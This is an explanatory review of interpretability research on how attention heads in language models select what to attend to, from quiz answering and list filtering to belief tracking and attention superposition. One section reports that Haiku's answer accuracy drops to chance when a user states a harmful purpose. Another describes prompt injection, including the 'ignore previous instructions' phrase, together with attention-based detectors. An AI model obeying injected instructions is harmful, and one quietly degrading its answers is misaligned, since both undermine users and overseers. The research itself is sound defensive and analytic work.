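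Luger and colleagues point out that a head could implement "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by giving A a higher score. Suppose A has a score of 6, B has a score of 3, and ten other words have scores of 0. B gets about 5% of the attention when A is present and 67% when it is absent, although the pairs behind B's own score are the same in both cases. The researchers don't know how often heads work like this, because so far they have studied only one query and one key at a time.

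One way to account for competition is to explain the attention weight instead of the score. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ACC++. The method takes what each earlier part of the model contributes to a head's query or keys, rather than dictionary features, and estimates how much each contribution affects the weight after softmax. It uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient as the contributions grow from a baseline to their full size.

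In the original "Maria" example, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attribute 0.58 to the "woman's name" pair, which is the full rise from an equal share of 0.33 to 0.91, and nothing to the other pairs. The averaging also reduces the problem that a gradient is almost zero when a head already puts nearly all its weight on one position.

ACC++ then removes the highest-ranked contributions one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. When it examines keys, it considers changes at all the competing positions, not just the attended one. Franco and colleagues tested it on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which a model should complete with "Mary". For Gemma-2 2B, the average graph had 87 nodes, compared with 688 under the team's previous method, which used a linear approximation of softmax. The new method also uses more narrowly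 defined contributions, so it isn't clear how much of the reduction comes from handling competition better.

### Distance between words

In models with rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by position, the matrix $M$ depends on the distance between the two words, so the same pair of features can contribute more when the words are closer together. A researcher can still compute exact contributions by using the matrix for that distance. But no entry in the list will show that the head attended to a word because it was nearby.

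Franco and colleagues move the rotation out of $M$ and into the residual vectors, so that each head has a single matrix for all distances. This simplifies the calculation but doesn't separate the effect of position from that of meaning.

The post *Attention feature tables in Gemma 2 residual streams* suggests a rough way to isolate the effect of position. It pairs an autoencoder's bias, a stand-in for the average residual stream, with itself at different distances. Rotary encoding makes this $b^\top M b$ term vary with distance, where it would otherwise be constant and cancel, so the term shows how much a head favours nearby tokens when the content is average. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, one head seemed to attend mostly to the previous token, while the preference of the others fell off more slowly with distance.

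### Too many pairs

The same post shows how hard it is to read the pairs from the weights. With about 16,000 features on each side, every head has more than 250 million pairing coefficients. Many of the largest pair a feature with itself, which makes sense, but others seem arbitrary, such as one that pairs faces with sounds. Poor feature labels may be partly responsible, and the coefficients don't account for rotary encoding. A large coefficient has no effect if the two features are never active together.

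A single prompt involves far fewer pairs, but each score can still have thousands. Adding up all the contributions that involve each feature shortens the list. However, the totals don't show which features match each other, and in the "Mary Sue" example those matches revealed that the head made two separate comparisons.

Another approach is to learn which pairs can be ignored. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, a 2024 post, describes dictionaries trained to reproduce the attention patterns of GPT-2 small, with 2,400 features each for queries and keys. Reproducing the queries and keys themselves would waste capacity, because much of their variation only changes scores so low that softmax reduces them to almost zero. The researchers then trained a mask to remove unnecessary pairs. Each layer they studied had about 69 million combinations of a query feature, a key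 feature and a head. They could remove over 99.9% of these and still reproduce the attention patterns accurately. Between 25,000 and 51,000 remained, and many of those were hard to interpret.

Jermyn and colleagues tried a stricter limit that they call QK diagonalization. Each query-side feature can interact with only one key-side partner, so 1,000 features on each side would give 1,000 pairs instead of a million. With the simplest kind of pair, in which each partner is a single direction, they struggled to reproduce attention patterns accurately while keeping few features active. Around a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of what they could reproduce, however many features they added. They suspect attention may be too complex to describe with a reasonable number of such pairs. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov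 and colleagues (2026) instead look for larger, interpretable components that can each span several directions.

### From pairs to rules

A list of feature pairs for one prompt may not predict what a head will do on another. Luger and colleagues studied a Haiku head that attends between the two parts of a year such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". On individual examples, the main pair was a feature for "1" and a feature for the three digits, which suggested that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit the attributions had not shown.

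In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to extract general rules instead. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small and looked for input patterns that activate or suppress each output feature. For each key-side feature, they computed pairing coefficients with query-side features. They also computed a value score, which measures how strongly the OV circuit connects the key-side feature to the output feature.

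The simplest rules are skip-grams, such as "[Canadian city] … speaks → English". In these, a key-side feature attracts attention and promotes the output. An absence rule describes a distractor, a feature that attracts attention but lowers the output, as "Montreal" would lower "English" in this example. When both kinds of feature appear several times, the result can be a counting rule. If $n$ words each promote the output by 1, $m$ distractors each lower it by 1, and the head attends equally to all of them, the total effect is

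$$\frac{n - m}{n + m}$$

which is positive only if there are more promoting words than distractors.

To find distractors, Friedman and colleagues start with the strongest skip-gram for an output feature. They then search for another key-side feature that pairs more strongly with the same query-side feature and has a negative value score. Their method partly automates the search for competition that Kamath and colleagues do by hand, but it would miss a competitor that attracts attention without directly lowering the output.

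One output feature, for example, seemed to respond to the end of web addresses, with "://" followed later by "com". The word "twitter" drew attention away from "://" and suppressed the feature. Someone looking only at texts that activate the feature could easily miss this. To test for a causal effect in the first layer, the researchers added one to four copies of a distractor word to the beginning of suitable texts. On average, the output feature became weaker as they added more copies.

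It is unclear how common distractors are. Friedman and colleagues give figures ranging from over a quarter of features in the first layer to a majority of skip-gram features. In ordinary text, between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram also contained its distractor.

The researchers kept the number of pairs manageable by considering only 100 key-side features for each output feature and 100 query-side partners for each of those. Around 100 skip-gram rules described most output features well, but the rules worked less well in later layers. The test was also fairly easy, because it measured only how well the rules distinguished the texts that activated a feature most strongly from texts that didn't activate it at all.

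The method also assumes that a head copies the same feature that attracts its attention. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true, and induction is a clear exception. In the classic induction circuit, the feature "the previous token was Aunt" attracts attention to "Sally", but the head copies "Sally", so a rule for such a head would have to describe the two features separately.

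## Selection rules found in attention heads

Researchers have worked out, at least partly, why some heads attend where they do. These heads use rules for picking the right option in a quiz, finding the fruit in a list, checking whether a statement is plausible, or looking up what a character in a story believes. These are rules for carrying out tasks, not goals. Nobody has shown that any of these heads attends more to a passage because of what it means for some outcome, as goal-relevant selection would require. But these cases are the best evidence so far on where in a model a selection rule can be located and how much of it a graph with frozen attention leaves out.

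### Choosing an option in a quiz

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a test question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the attribution graph from March 2025, a direct edge ran from features at the letter B in the list to the output "B". Any question with B as its answer could have produced that edge.

Anthropic's researchers suspected a mechanism with four steps, which the graph couldn't test:

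1. A head copies "B" to the tokens of "1945".
2. A "correct answer" feature becomes active on those tokens.
3. At the end of the prompt, a query matches this feature, so a head attends to "1945" and copies the "B" information from there.
4. That information makes later heads attend to the letter B itself.

Kamath and colleagues used head loadings and QK attributions to find that a fairly small group of heads carries the edges. These heads' scores at the right option come from "correct answer" features on the key side, which pair with a query-side feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. They also pair with the constant part of the query, which biases the heads toward correct answers on any prompt.

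Suppose the "correct answer" feature adds 1 to the right option's score through the constant part and another 2 through the quiz feature, while the two wrong options score 0. In a quiz, the right option gets a weight of $e^3/(e^3+2) = 0.91$. Without the quiz feature, it would get $e/(e+2) = 0.58$, so the heads would still give it the most weight.

The researchers then turned down the "correct answer" features at option B, on the key side only, and in some runs added them at A or C instead. The model's answer changed accordingly, which is good evidence that these features direct attention on this prompt.

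The trace stops before it reaches the model's knowledge of history. The "correct answer" features seem to depend on features at the "1945" token that link the year to the end of the war, and on features in the question that represent the end of the war. But error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens, so it isn't clear how the model matched the year to the question.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) similarly divides multiple-choice answering into two stages, deciding on an answer and then binding it to a letter. Because a model may encode the right answer but still have trouble producing its letter, *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) uses the attention scores of "select-and-copy" heads to measure which option the model favours.

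### When the question comes last

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out that a "correct answer" feature can't explain every multiple-choice answer, because a token can receive information only from earlier tokens. If the options come before the question, the model can't mark the correct one as it reads them. The same problem arises if the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, because whether the first option is correct depends on the second.

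But some models do well in both orders. Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct answered 98.6% of a set of school science questions correctly when the question came first and 91.8% when the options came first. For three combinations of model and question type, the post lists the heads that contribute most directly to the correct answer, and the lists for the two orders are nearly identical.

This doesn't conflict with the steering results in Haiku, where the question came first. A list of heads also explains little about mechanism, as the post acknowledges, because the same heads could respond to a "correct answer" feature in one order and to something else in the other.

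A different task provides some evidence of such a switch. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, gave Llama-70B lists of objects followed by a request, such as to find the fruit. Some heads in the middle layers attended from the final token to the fruit. They recorded the query from one of these heads and inserted it into a prompt that asked for the vehicle in another list. The head then attended to the fruit in the new list.

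The query therefore contained the condition "is a fruit" in a form that worked on other lists. The transplant succeeded 80% of the time even when the original list contained no fruit, so the condition didn't depend on any particular fruit.

Changing one head was often not enough, since other heads compensated. The researchers therefore trained a mask to select which heads' queries to transplant. It selected 79 heads, less than 2% of the total, and the researchers call these filter heads. When all 79 queries were transplanted, the model chose the intended item in 86.3% of cases. The same heads worked almost as well for professions (83.6%) and less well for nationalities (50.4%), but failed for words that rhyme (4.1%), so they seem to filter by meaning rather than sound. Adding the queries for two conditions, such as "fruit" and "vehicle", produced a query for items that met either condition,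 and this worked 65% of the time.

The model also needs these heads. The researchers took prompts it normally gets right and blocked the filter heads from carrying information from the list or the question to the final token. Accuracy fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they blocked 79 random heads in the same way. For counting the matching items, however, blocking the heads identified for that task lowered accuracy only to 89.8%, so the model must have another way to count.

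To find out what the keys contribute, Sen Sharma and colleagues transplanted the "fruit" queries and then swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model chose the unrelated item in 78.3% of cases. So the query holds the condition, each key holds the meaning of its item, and the head's weights compare the two. A graph with frozen attention would show an item's name reaching the output. But if the word "fruit" in the request affected only the filter heads' queries, the graph would have no edge from that word through those heads.

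Putting the question before the list reduced the transplants' success to almost zero. The researchers suspected that the model was checking each item as it read the list and storing a flag on the ones that matched. To test this, they replaced the items' internal states so that only one item carried a flag. That item answered neither the prompt's own question nor the question from which they had copied the state of the final tokens. When they inserted the copied state in the early to middle layers, the model consistently chose the flagged item.

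So a model can use a query-side rule for a task in one prompt and a key-side mark for the same task in another. The two mechanisms also run side by side. Filter-head queries from question-first prompts still worked 39.8% of the time when the researchers moved them into question-last prompts. This could explain the similar lists of heads in the LessWrong post, although nobody has tested that directly. Someone who finds a selection rule in one prompt format therefore can't assume the model uses it in another.

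In Haiku, a query-side condition controls when attention heads apply a particular transformation. Given the French for "The opposite of 'small' is", the model answers "grand". Kamath and colleagues found that a limited group of heads turns "small" into "large", and that "opposite" features on the query side help direct where those heads attend. When they suppressed those features, the model predicted "petit" and its synonyms instead. Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

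The head that attends to an item may also have little to do with choosing it. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a model that handles images and text has to work through the matching panels of a picture and give the letter of each. "Gaze heads" attend to the next panel and copy its letter. The researchers inserted the outputs of 64 heads from one run into another, and in 61.9% of cases this changed the next panel to the one from the first run. When they held the gaze heads' queries fixed, the same insertion had no effect.

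The other heads in the set must therefore act by changing what the gaze heads' queries match. The researchers also searched for individual heads that make the choice but found none. They removed up to 64 of the most likely candidates, and the next letter stayed the same in at least 87.1% of cases. QK attributions for a gaze head would list the features in its query, but a researcher would then have to trace those features back through many heads in several layers.

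### A general matcher for relevant content

At least one of the heads that Kamath and colleagues found does more than select answers in the quiz. Luger and colleagues examined that head on ordinary text, and none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions.

QK attributions showed a common pattern across a range of examples. Key-side features represented content that the model had marked as relevant in some way, and query-side features indicated that the model was about to produce content with that mark. The attention head then copied what was stored at the attended token. Examples included sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers.

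Different examples involved completely different features. The query feature for quizzes was never active together with the key feature for sentiment, so the head might have been applying separate rules. To check, the researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that gave similar results. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in other settings. These features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them to almost the same direction.

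The general rule is therefore in the weights. A list of active features would contain "correct answer" on one prompt and a sentiment feature on another, with nothing to connect them.

Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general function, but they examined only a handful of examples. The description "relevant content" is also too vague to test on new text, because nearly anything a head attends to could count as relevant in hindsight.

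### Attending to the odd one out

Another head in Haiku has a rule that is easier to state. It attends from a word to a name that doesn't match it. In one sentence, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. With a list of countries, it attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only one outside Europe.

Luger and colleagues tested the pattern on 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others.

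The head does this by suppressing a country's own cities. The researchers computed its query for each country and its key for each city, and subtracted the average from each. The query for a country had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. (Negative values mean the vectors point in roughly opposite directions.) In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are slightly similar, at +0.17, so the query and key weights reverse the relationship.

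The foreign city gets the most attention even though nothing raises its score. Suppose the four cities that belong each have a score of −2 and the foreign one has 0. The foreign city's weight is then

$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + 4e^{-2}} = \frac{1}{1.54} = 0.65$$

compared with 0.2 if all five scores were equal. The feature pairs that explain the choice are therefore those of the other four cities. A graph with frozen attention could show only information moving from the foreign city to the country's name.

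On ordinary text, the rule is much harder to recognise from the words alone. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The largest contribution came from pairing an "Ivory Coast" feature with a "Zambian" feature. An earlier head had written the "Zambian" feature at "a" after attending to the name of a Zambian charity.

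When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" dropped to 0.08. This fits the rule, since the two places match. But the median for the other 51 African countries was only 0.27, so much of the drop comes from removing "Ivory Coast" rather than inserting a match. Luger and colleagues say that same-set suppression is only part of what this head does with places. Some of its strongest examples don't involve places.

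### Checking a statement without working out the answer

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the expected method, in which the model recalls the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question.

The answer "Yes" traced back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" to a feature for discordant statements. In both cases, the strongest inputs came from features at "banana", many of which were generic noun features. These inputs differed a little between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers.

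Different heads carried the edges in each case, "concordance heads" in the yellow case and "discordance heads" in the red case. In the concordance heads, a "yellow" feature on the query side and "banana" features on the key side raise the attention score, while "red" and "banana" lower it. In the discordance heads, the signs are reversed. The comparison therefore happens in the QK circuit, and its result is how much attention "banana" receives.

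Suppose the pair contributes +2 or −2 to the score of "banana", and the head's only alternative is a token with a score of 0. A concordance head would give "banana" a weight of 0.88 at "yellow" and only 0.12 at "red". Its OV circuit maps what it reads at "banana" to the "plausible property" feature, which would get about seven times as much input from the head at "yellow" as at "red". A discordance head would attend to "banana" more at "red" and write "discordant statement".

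The researchers tested this by turning a "yellow" feature down and a "red" feature up in only these heads' queries. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind was also enough to flip the answer.

Turning "No" into "Yes" took a stronger push on the concordance heads than turning "Yes" into "No" took on the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement, all of which have to fit, whereas one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. A person can likewise reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without multiplying.

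The same heads seem to check sums. For "18+5=23", the query at "23" contains a feature for numbers that are five apart, which pairs with the "5" in the sum. Replacing the 5 with a 6 reverses the signs of the contributions. Again, the researchers didn't see clear evidence that the model first works out the total. They don't yet know how many kinds of statement these heads can check.

This rule is mostly in the query and key weights, which make "yellow" match "banana". A frozen graph would contain the edges from "banana", but none from "yellow" through these heads, even though the colour determines the answer.

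### Looking up what a character believes

The heads discussed so far match words by what they mean. A model can also find a passage through a label that marks where it belongs in the text. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave a model short stories. In one example, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, without seeing each other. The model then has to say what one of them believes a container holds.

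According to the researchers, Llama-3-70B-Instruct labels the characters, the containers and the drinks by the order in which they appear. It then makes two lookups, which they call lookbacks:

1. At "coffee", the model stores the labels "second character" and "second container". When the question mentions Carla and her container, copies of the same labels form a query at the end of the prompt. The query matches the key at "coffee", and a head brings back the label "second drink".
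2. "Second drink" then forms a new query, which matches the same label at "coffee". This time a head brings back the word itself.

The best evidence for the second lookup is an experiment in which the model gave an answer that was wrong for both stories. The researchers wrote another story with the order of the characters and containers swapped and with new drinks, so that the correct answer was "tea", the first drink. They then copied the model's state at the final token of this story into the original one. The model should have said "tea" if the state contained the word itself. Instead it said "beer", the first drink in the original story, which suggests that the state contained only the label "first drink" and that the model used it to look up the word in the original story.

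The model said "beer" when the researchers copied the state from a layer between 34 and 52, and "tea" when they copied it from a layer after 56. The model therefore has the label first and replaces it with the word between layers 52 and 56. The researchers used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, and found the same mechanism in two other models.

A frozen graph might well show only the word "coffee" moving to the answer. It would omit the first lookup, because that lookup's result, "second drink", is used only to form a query.

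If Carla can see what Bob does in the story, the model needs a third lookup, because she now knows about his drink too. For this lookup, the researchers could see that a query and a key have to match. Copying the activations for the sentence about who sees whom from another story changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23. Copying those for the question and the final tokens changed it only after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when the researchers copied both.

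More recently, Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how a model chooses between a belief and the truth. They used sentences like "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Models of about 7 billion parameters can answer correctly about either. The researchers looked for a small part of the model's internal state that controls the colour it attributes to Anna, and found that changing it affected answers about reality 89–95% as much as answers about her belief. The stored colour is evidently not marked as belief or reality.

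The choice depends instead on what the researchers call a router, a separate part of the state at the point where the model answers. Copying the router from another prompt switches the answer from the believed colour to the real one, or the reverse, without transferring the other prompt's colours. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), extends the account to counterfactual, fictional and temporal contexts.

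If a selection rule works like this, inspecting the stored passages won't reveal which one the model will use. However, Steele and colleagues changed the residual stream, not the queries. They say a test on queries and keys is still needed to show that the router works through attention as the lookbacks do. Lee and colleagues studied queries and keys directly and found components in them for categories of meaning and for binding. These would fit filter heads and lookbacks respectively, but they don't show whether the router works through attention in the same way.

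### Attention to competing instructions

The rules matter more for safety when a model must choose between instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material the model is supposed to treat as data, such as a line in an email telling it to ignore previous instructions. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Attention Tracker* that during these attacks, certain heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one. Across several types of attack, the more often an attack succeeded, the less attention the original instruction received.

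They turned this "distraction effect" into a detector. For each head $h$, the published code computes the share of attention that goes to the instruction $I$ rather than the data $D$:

$$F_h = \frac{A_h(I)}{A_h(I) + A_h(D)}$$

Here $A_h$ is the sum of the attention weights from the last token of the prompt. The detector averages $A_h$ over the heads that showed the effect on a synthetic set made from 30 random sentences, and flags a prompt if the average is low.

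The effect is less general than it first appeared. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested the detector on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They measured AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Test set | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
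| Short prompts with a single injected instruction | 0.97 |
| Attacks on an email assistant | 0.89 |
| Attacks through the output of tools | 0.72 |
| Banking and Slack tasks carried out by an agent | 0.57 |

In the agent tasks, the injected text sits inside long, structured records that the model has retrieved, and the shares for attacks and harmless prompts largely overlap. In the smallest model, 41.7% of the heads moved the other way, attending relatively more to the original instruction during an attack. The exact figures are uncertain because the agent tests had only 51 samples and about a quarter of the heads changed direction too often under resampling to be reliable. The heads that distinguished attacks in these tasks were mostly different from those that did so elsewhere. A classifier that used both kinds of shift reached 0.94 after training on similar agent tasks.

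Both groups measured attention patterns without explaining them, so we don't know where the selection rule is computed. The heads may respond to anything phrased as an instruction, or to the word "ignore". Alternatively, earlier layers may have already determined which instruction to follow, in which case the heads only implement that choice. A graph with frozen attention patterns would show that the injected instruction drives the output, but not why it displaced the original.

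Studies of conflicts between a developer's system prompt and a user's request provide some evidence both that the model decides which to follow outside its attention heads and that the heads affect the outcome. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B encodes which side will win, even though the model usually follows the user. Pushing the residual stream along a suitable direction raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. This result covers one model and four conflicts about things like formatting and style. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that steering the heads that contributed most directly to the output in such conflicts worked better than steering the remaining heads, which in some settings was worse than not steering at all.

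### When the user states a harmful purpose

One published case comes closer than the others to selection based on values. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic wrote 129 two-option questions, and Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, Haiku's accuracy fell to 48.1%.

The answer-selection heads no longer attended reliably to the correct option. The model still seemed to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since the "correct answer" features were more active on the correct option than on the incorrect one in about 93% of cases. No later layer reversed a correct choice.

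The researchers traced the change mainly to one feature on the query side. In other text, it is active when the model detects something harmful in a request and offers an alternative, so they call it "refuse and redirect". It interacts with "harm detection" features on the key side, lowering the attention score wherever they are active. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The "refuse and redirect" feature hardly interacts with the "correct answer" features.

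Suppressing "refuse and redirect" restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is strong evidence that the feature acts through attention. The evidence on the key side is less clear. Lowering the "harm detection" features at the correct option didn't consistently help, but raising them at the incorrect option restored accuracy to 81%. The second result is expected under softmax, since a penalty changes the balance between two options only if it is larger for one of them. Error terms also interact with the "refuse and redirect" feature, so this account is incomplete.

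This rule is encoded in a query-side feature, a key-side feature and the weights that pair them. The "refuse and redirect" feature might still appear in a frozen graph if it affected the output in another way, but the graph would omit its effect on the choice of option. A reader of the graph would see the wrong letter reach the output and could easily conclude that the model didn't know the answer.

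The model's accuracy of 48.1% is about what guessing between two options would give, so it need not mean that the model withholds the answer to prevent harm. A model that reliably chose the wrong answer would score close to zero. Before its final stages of training, the model answered all the questions correctly despite the harmful statements, so the behaviour is probably related to how Anthropic trained it to refuse.

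A learned reaction to harmful phrases and a concern with consequences would explain the results equally well. As with the scoring note, researchers could distinguish the two by keeping the harmful phrases but making them irrelevant to the answer, for instance by attributing them to a character in a novel. If accuracy stayed low, the heads would be reacting to the phrases themselves.

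## Attention heads and learned replacements as units of analysis

Almost everything researchers know about selection rules comes from studying attention heads, alone or in groups. But a head may not be a natural unit of explanation, just as a neuron usually isn't. Transcoders address this in MLPs by replacing neurons with features that are easier to interpret. Researchers have built several counterparts for attention, but none is widely accepted. Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they didn't know how to do for an attention layer what transcoders do for an MLP.

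Part of the reason is that a transcoder has a similar form to the MLP it approximates. Both consist of units that each write in a single direction, so the features could plausibly match parts of the real computation, and each one is simple enough to label. The natural counterpart for attention would be a layer with many more heads than the original, each with one recognisable function. Such a layer is hard to find because a head can have several unrelated functions, several heads can share one function, and a single function can require a comparison along many dimensions.

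### One head with several jobs

In an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one head helps the model keep track of the width of a line of text by attending from a line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, the same head also attends between the two parts of years such as 1776 and between the parts of long words, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Researchers call a head with unrelated functions polysemantic.

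The researchers checked whether the head itself treats these cases differently. For the token pairs on which it had the largest effect, they plotted its queries, keys and outputs along the directions of greatest variation. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. This suggests that the head does distinguish them, but the directions of greatest variation need not be the ones that affect attention scores. A more direct test would be to build three heads, each with one of the behaviours, and check whether together they reproduce the original.

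Separating the jobs doesn't fully explain them either. The head's cutoff at the year 1986, for example, remains unexplained.

A polysemantic neuron always involves superposition, though a polysemantic head doesn't have to. A neuron can only scale one fixed output vector. If that vector is (1, 1) and the neuron activates at 3 for both years and line breaks, later layers receive (3, 3) from it in both cases. They can distinguish the two only by using other neurons, which makes this superposition.

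A head's output depends on what it reads, so the head can write in many directions. It might write (3, 0) after attending within a year and (0, 3) after attending to a line break. A later feature that reads only the first number would then respond to years and ignore line breaks, without help from any other head. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head works like this or also shares its jobs with other heads. If it does its jobs alone, researchers could isolate each one by splitting the head. Otherwise, they would also have to gather the parts done by other heads.

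### One job spread over several heads

In attention superposition, several heads share one job, and each head takes part in many jobs. A job could therefore be visible only when the heads are considered together. In a made-up example, at "she" in "Maria paid Tom. Then she", one head reads name information and adds it to the residual stream, while another subtracts the name information it reads. The second head puts half its attention on a marker at the start of the text, where there is nothing to copy.

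| | "Maria" | "Tom" | Start marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of the head that adds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attention of the head that subtracts | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Name information copied by both together | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Together the heads copy only "Maria". If we explained only the first head's scores, we would conclude that the model does not distinguish between the two names.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone has found attention superposition in a real model. In the news list for its software library, *Llamascopium*, the OpenMOSS interpretability team at Fudan University describes the result of its 2024 study of an Othello model as an example of attention superposition "in the wild". Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic reported "significant evidence of attention superposition" in April 2025. A year later, Luger and colleagues, who include some of the same people, wrote that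 they suspect it exists but "have no confirmed example in a real LLM".

The disagreement is partly about what counts as evidence. The Othello study found features to which several heads contributed, but this could also happen if the heads did the same thing. Luger and colleagues want an example of behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several are studied together. A group of Haiku heads that jointly compute where to break a line doesn't qualify, because each is interpretable on its own. Anthropic's researchers have produced forms of attention superposition in toy models, but it isn't clear that these reflect something that occurs in real heads.

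### One job in many dimensions

Even an attention head that performs a single function without other heads can be hard to describe, because its QK circuit may compare queries and keys along many dimensions. The number of independent dimensions is the circuit's rank.

With a rank of 1, the head reduces each query to a number $r$ and each key to a number $c$, and the score is $r \times c$. That is enough for a simple rule such as "attend to names", but not for making each country's name attend most to its own capital. If $r$ is positive, the capital with the largest $c$ gets the highest score, and if $r$ is negative, the one with the smallest $c$ does, so at most two countries can attend most to their own capital.

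Two dimensions would in principle allow any number of matches. We could space the countries evenly around a circle and give each capital the same direction as its country. But with 100 countries and vectors of length 1, the right capital's score would be only 0.002 higher than the scores of the capitals next to it on the circle. To raise this difference to 3, which is enough for softmax to clearly favour the right capital, the head would have to multiply all the scores by about 1,500. Heads that distinguish many things are therefore likely to use many dimensions.

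Luger and colleagues doubt that a sum of rank-1 heads can approximate every real head. Most jobs may need only two to six dimensions, which researchers have some experience interpreting, but some may need nearly all of a head's dimensions. Their candidate for a single high-rank job is the answer-selection head, whose queries and keys form one continuous cloud with no clusters. Splitting such a head into simpler pieces could make it harder to understand, because it would be harder to see what the pieces have in common.

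### Training a wider attention layer

Jermyn and colleagues first tried to deal with all three difficulties together. They trained a layer with many heads to reproduce the output of an original attention layer, with a penalty that favours simple heads:

$$\left(\|W_{QK}\|_* \; \|W_{OV}\|_*\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

Here $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are the weight products for a head's QK and OV circuits. The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its dimensions.

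In a simple example, $\beta = 0.75$ and every singular value in use is 1. Two unrelated jobs each match one thing and copy one thing. In separate heads, each job has a penalty of 1, for a total of 2. In a single head, both norms would be 2 and the penalty would be $4^{0.75} \approx 2.8$. The penalty therefore favours splitting the jobs.

An induction job that matches along two dimensions and copies along two others also has a penalty of 2.8 as a single head. Using a separate head for each combination of a matching dimension and a copying dimension would take four heads, with a total penalty of 4. The penalty therefore correctly favors keeping the job in one head.

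Training was less successful than the theory. The researchers found some heads that completed specific phrases and some that seemed to perform induction, but the results were messy. The method was hard to scale to many heads, and they had no clear way to compare the many possible versions of the penalty. They thought the approach could probably work, though not easily, and moved on to simpler designs that addressed one part of the problem at a time.

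### Reusing the model's own attention patterns

One of those designs, the multi-token transcoder, takes its attention patterns from the original heads and learns how to mix them. At each position $j$, an encoder computes the activation $a_{j,f}$ of feature $f$. The feature then moves to position $i$:

$$z_{i,f} = \sum_j \Big(c_{f,0}\,\delta_{ij} + \sum_h c_{f,h}\, A^h_{ij}\Big)\, a_{j,f}$$

The coefficients $c_{f,h}$ determine how much the feature uses the pattern of each head $h$ and are the same on every prompt. The term with $\delta_{ij}$, which is 1 when positions $i$ and $j$ are the same and 0 otherwise, lets information stay at its current position. At the destination, the feature writes its decoder vector in proportion to $z_{i,f}$.

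In the example with two names, a feature with coefficients of 1 for the first head and −1 for the second would copy only "Maria". A multi-token transcoder can therefore use one feature to represent something that neither head does alone.

Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s or the first place where a repeating pattern in code breaks. Another followed sentiment that the text was about to reverse, and its output was positive before the reversal and negative afterwards. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads.

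To test for attention superposition, the researchers restricted every feature to a single head. At the same reconstruction error, the restricted version typically needed two to four times as many active features, and it attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. They took this as moderate evidence for superposition. However, each feature had to use the same head on every text, so the restricted version would also perform worse if several heads did the same job in different contexts.

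They also found signs of sharing between layers. An autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error. Both layers had clear induction heads, so some of the reduction may come simply from the layers copying similar information.

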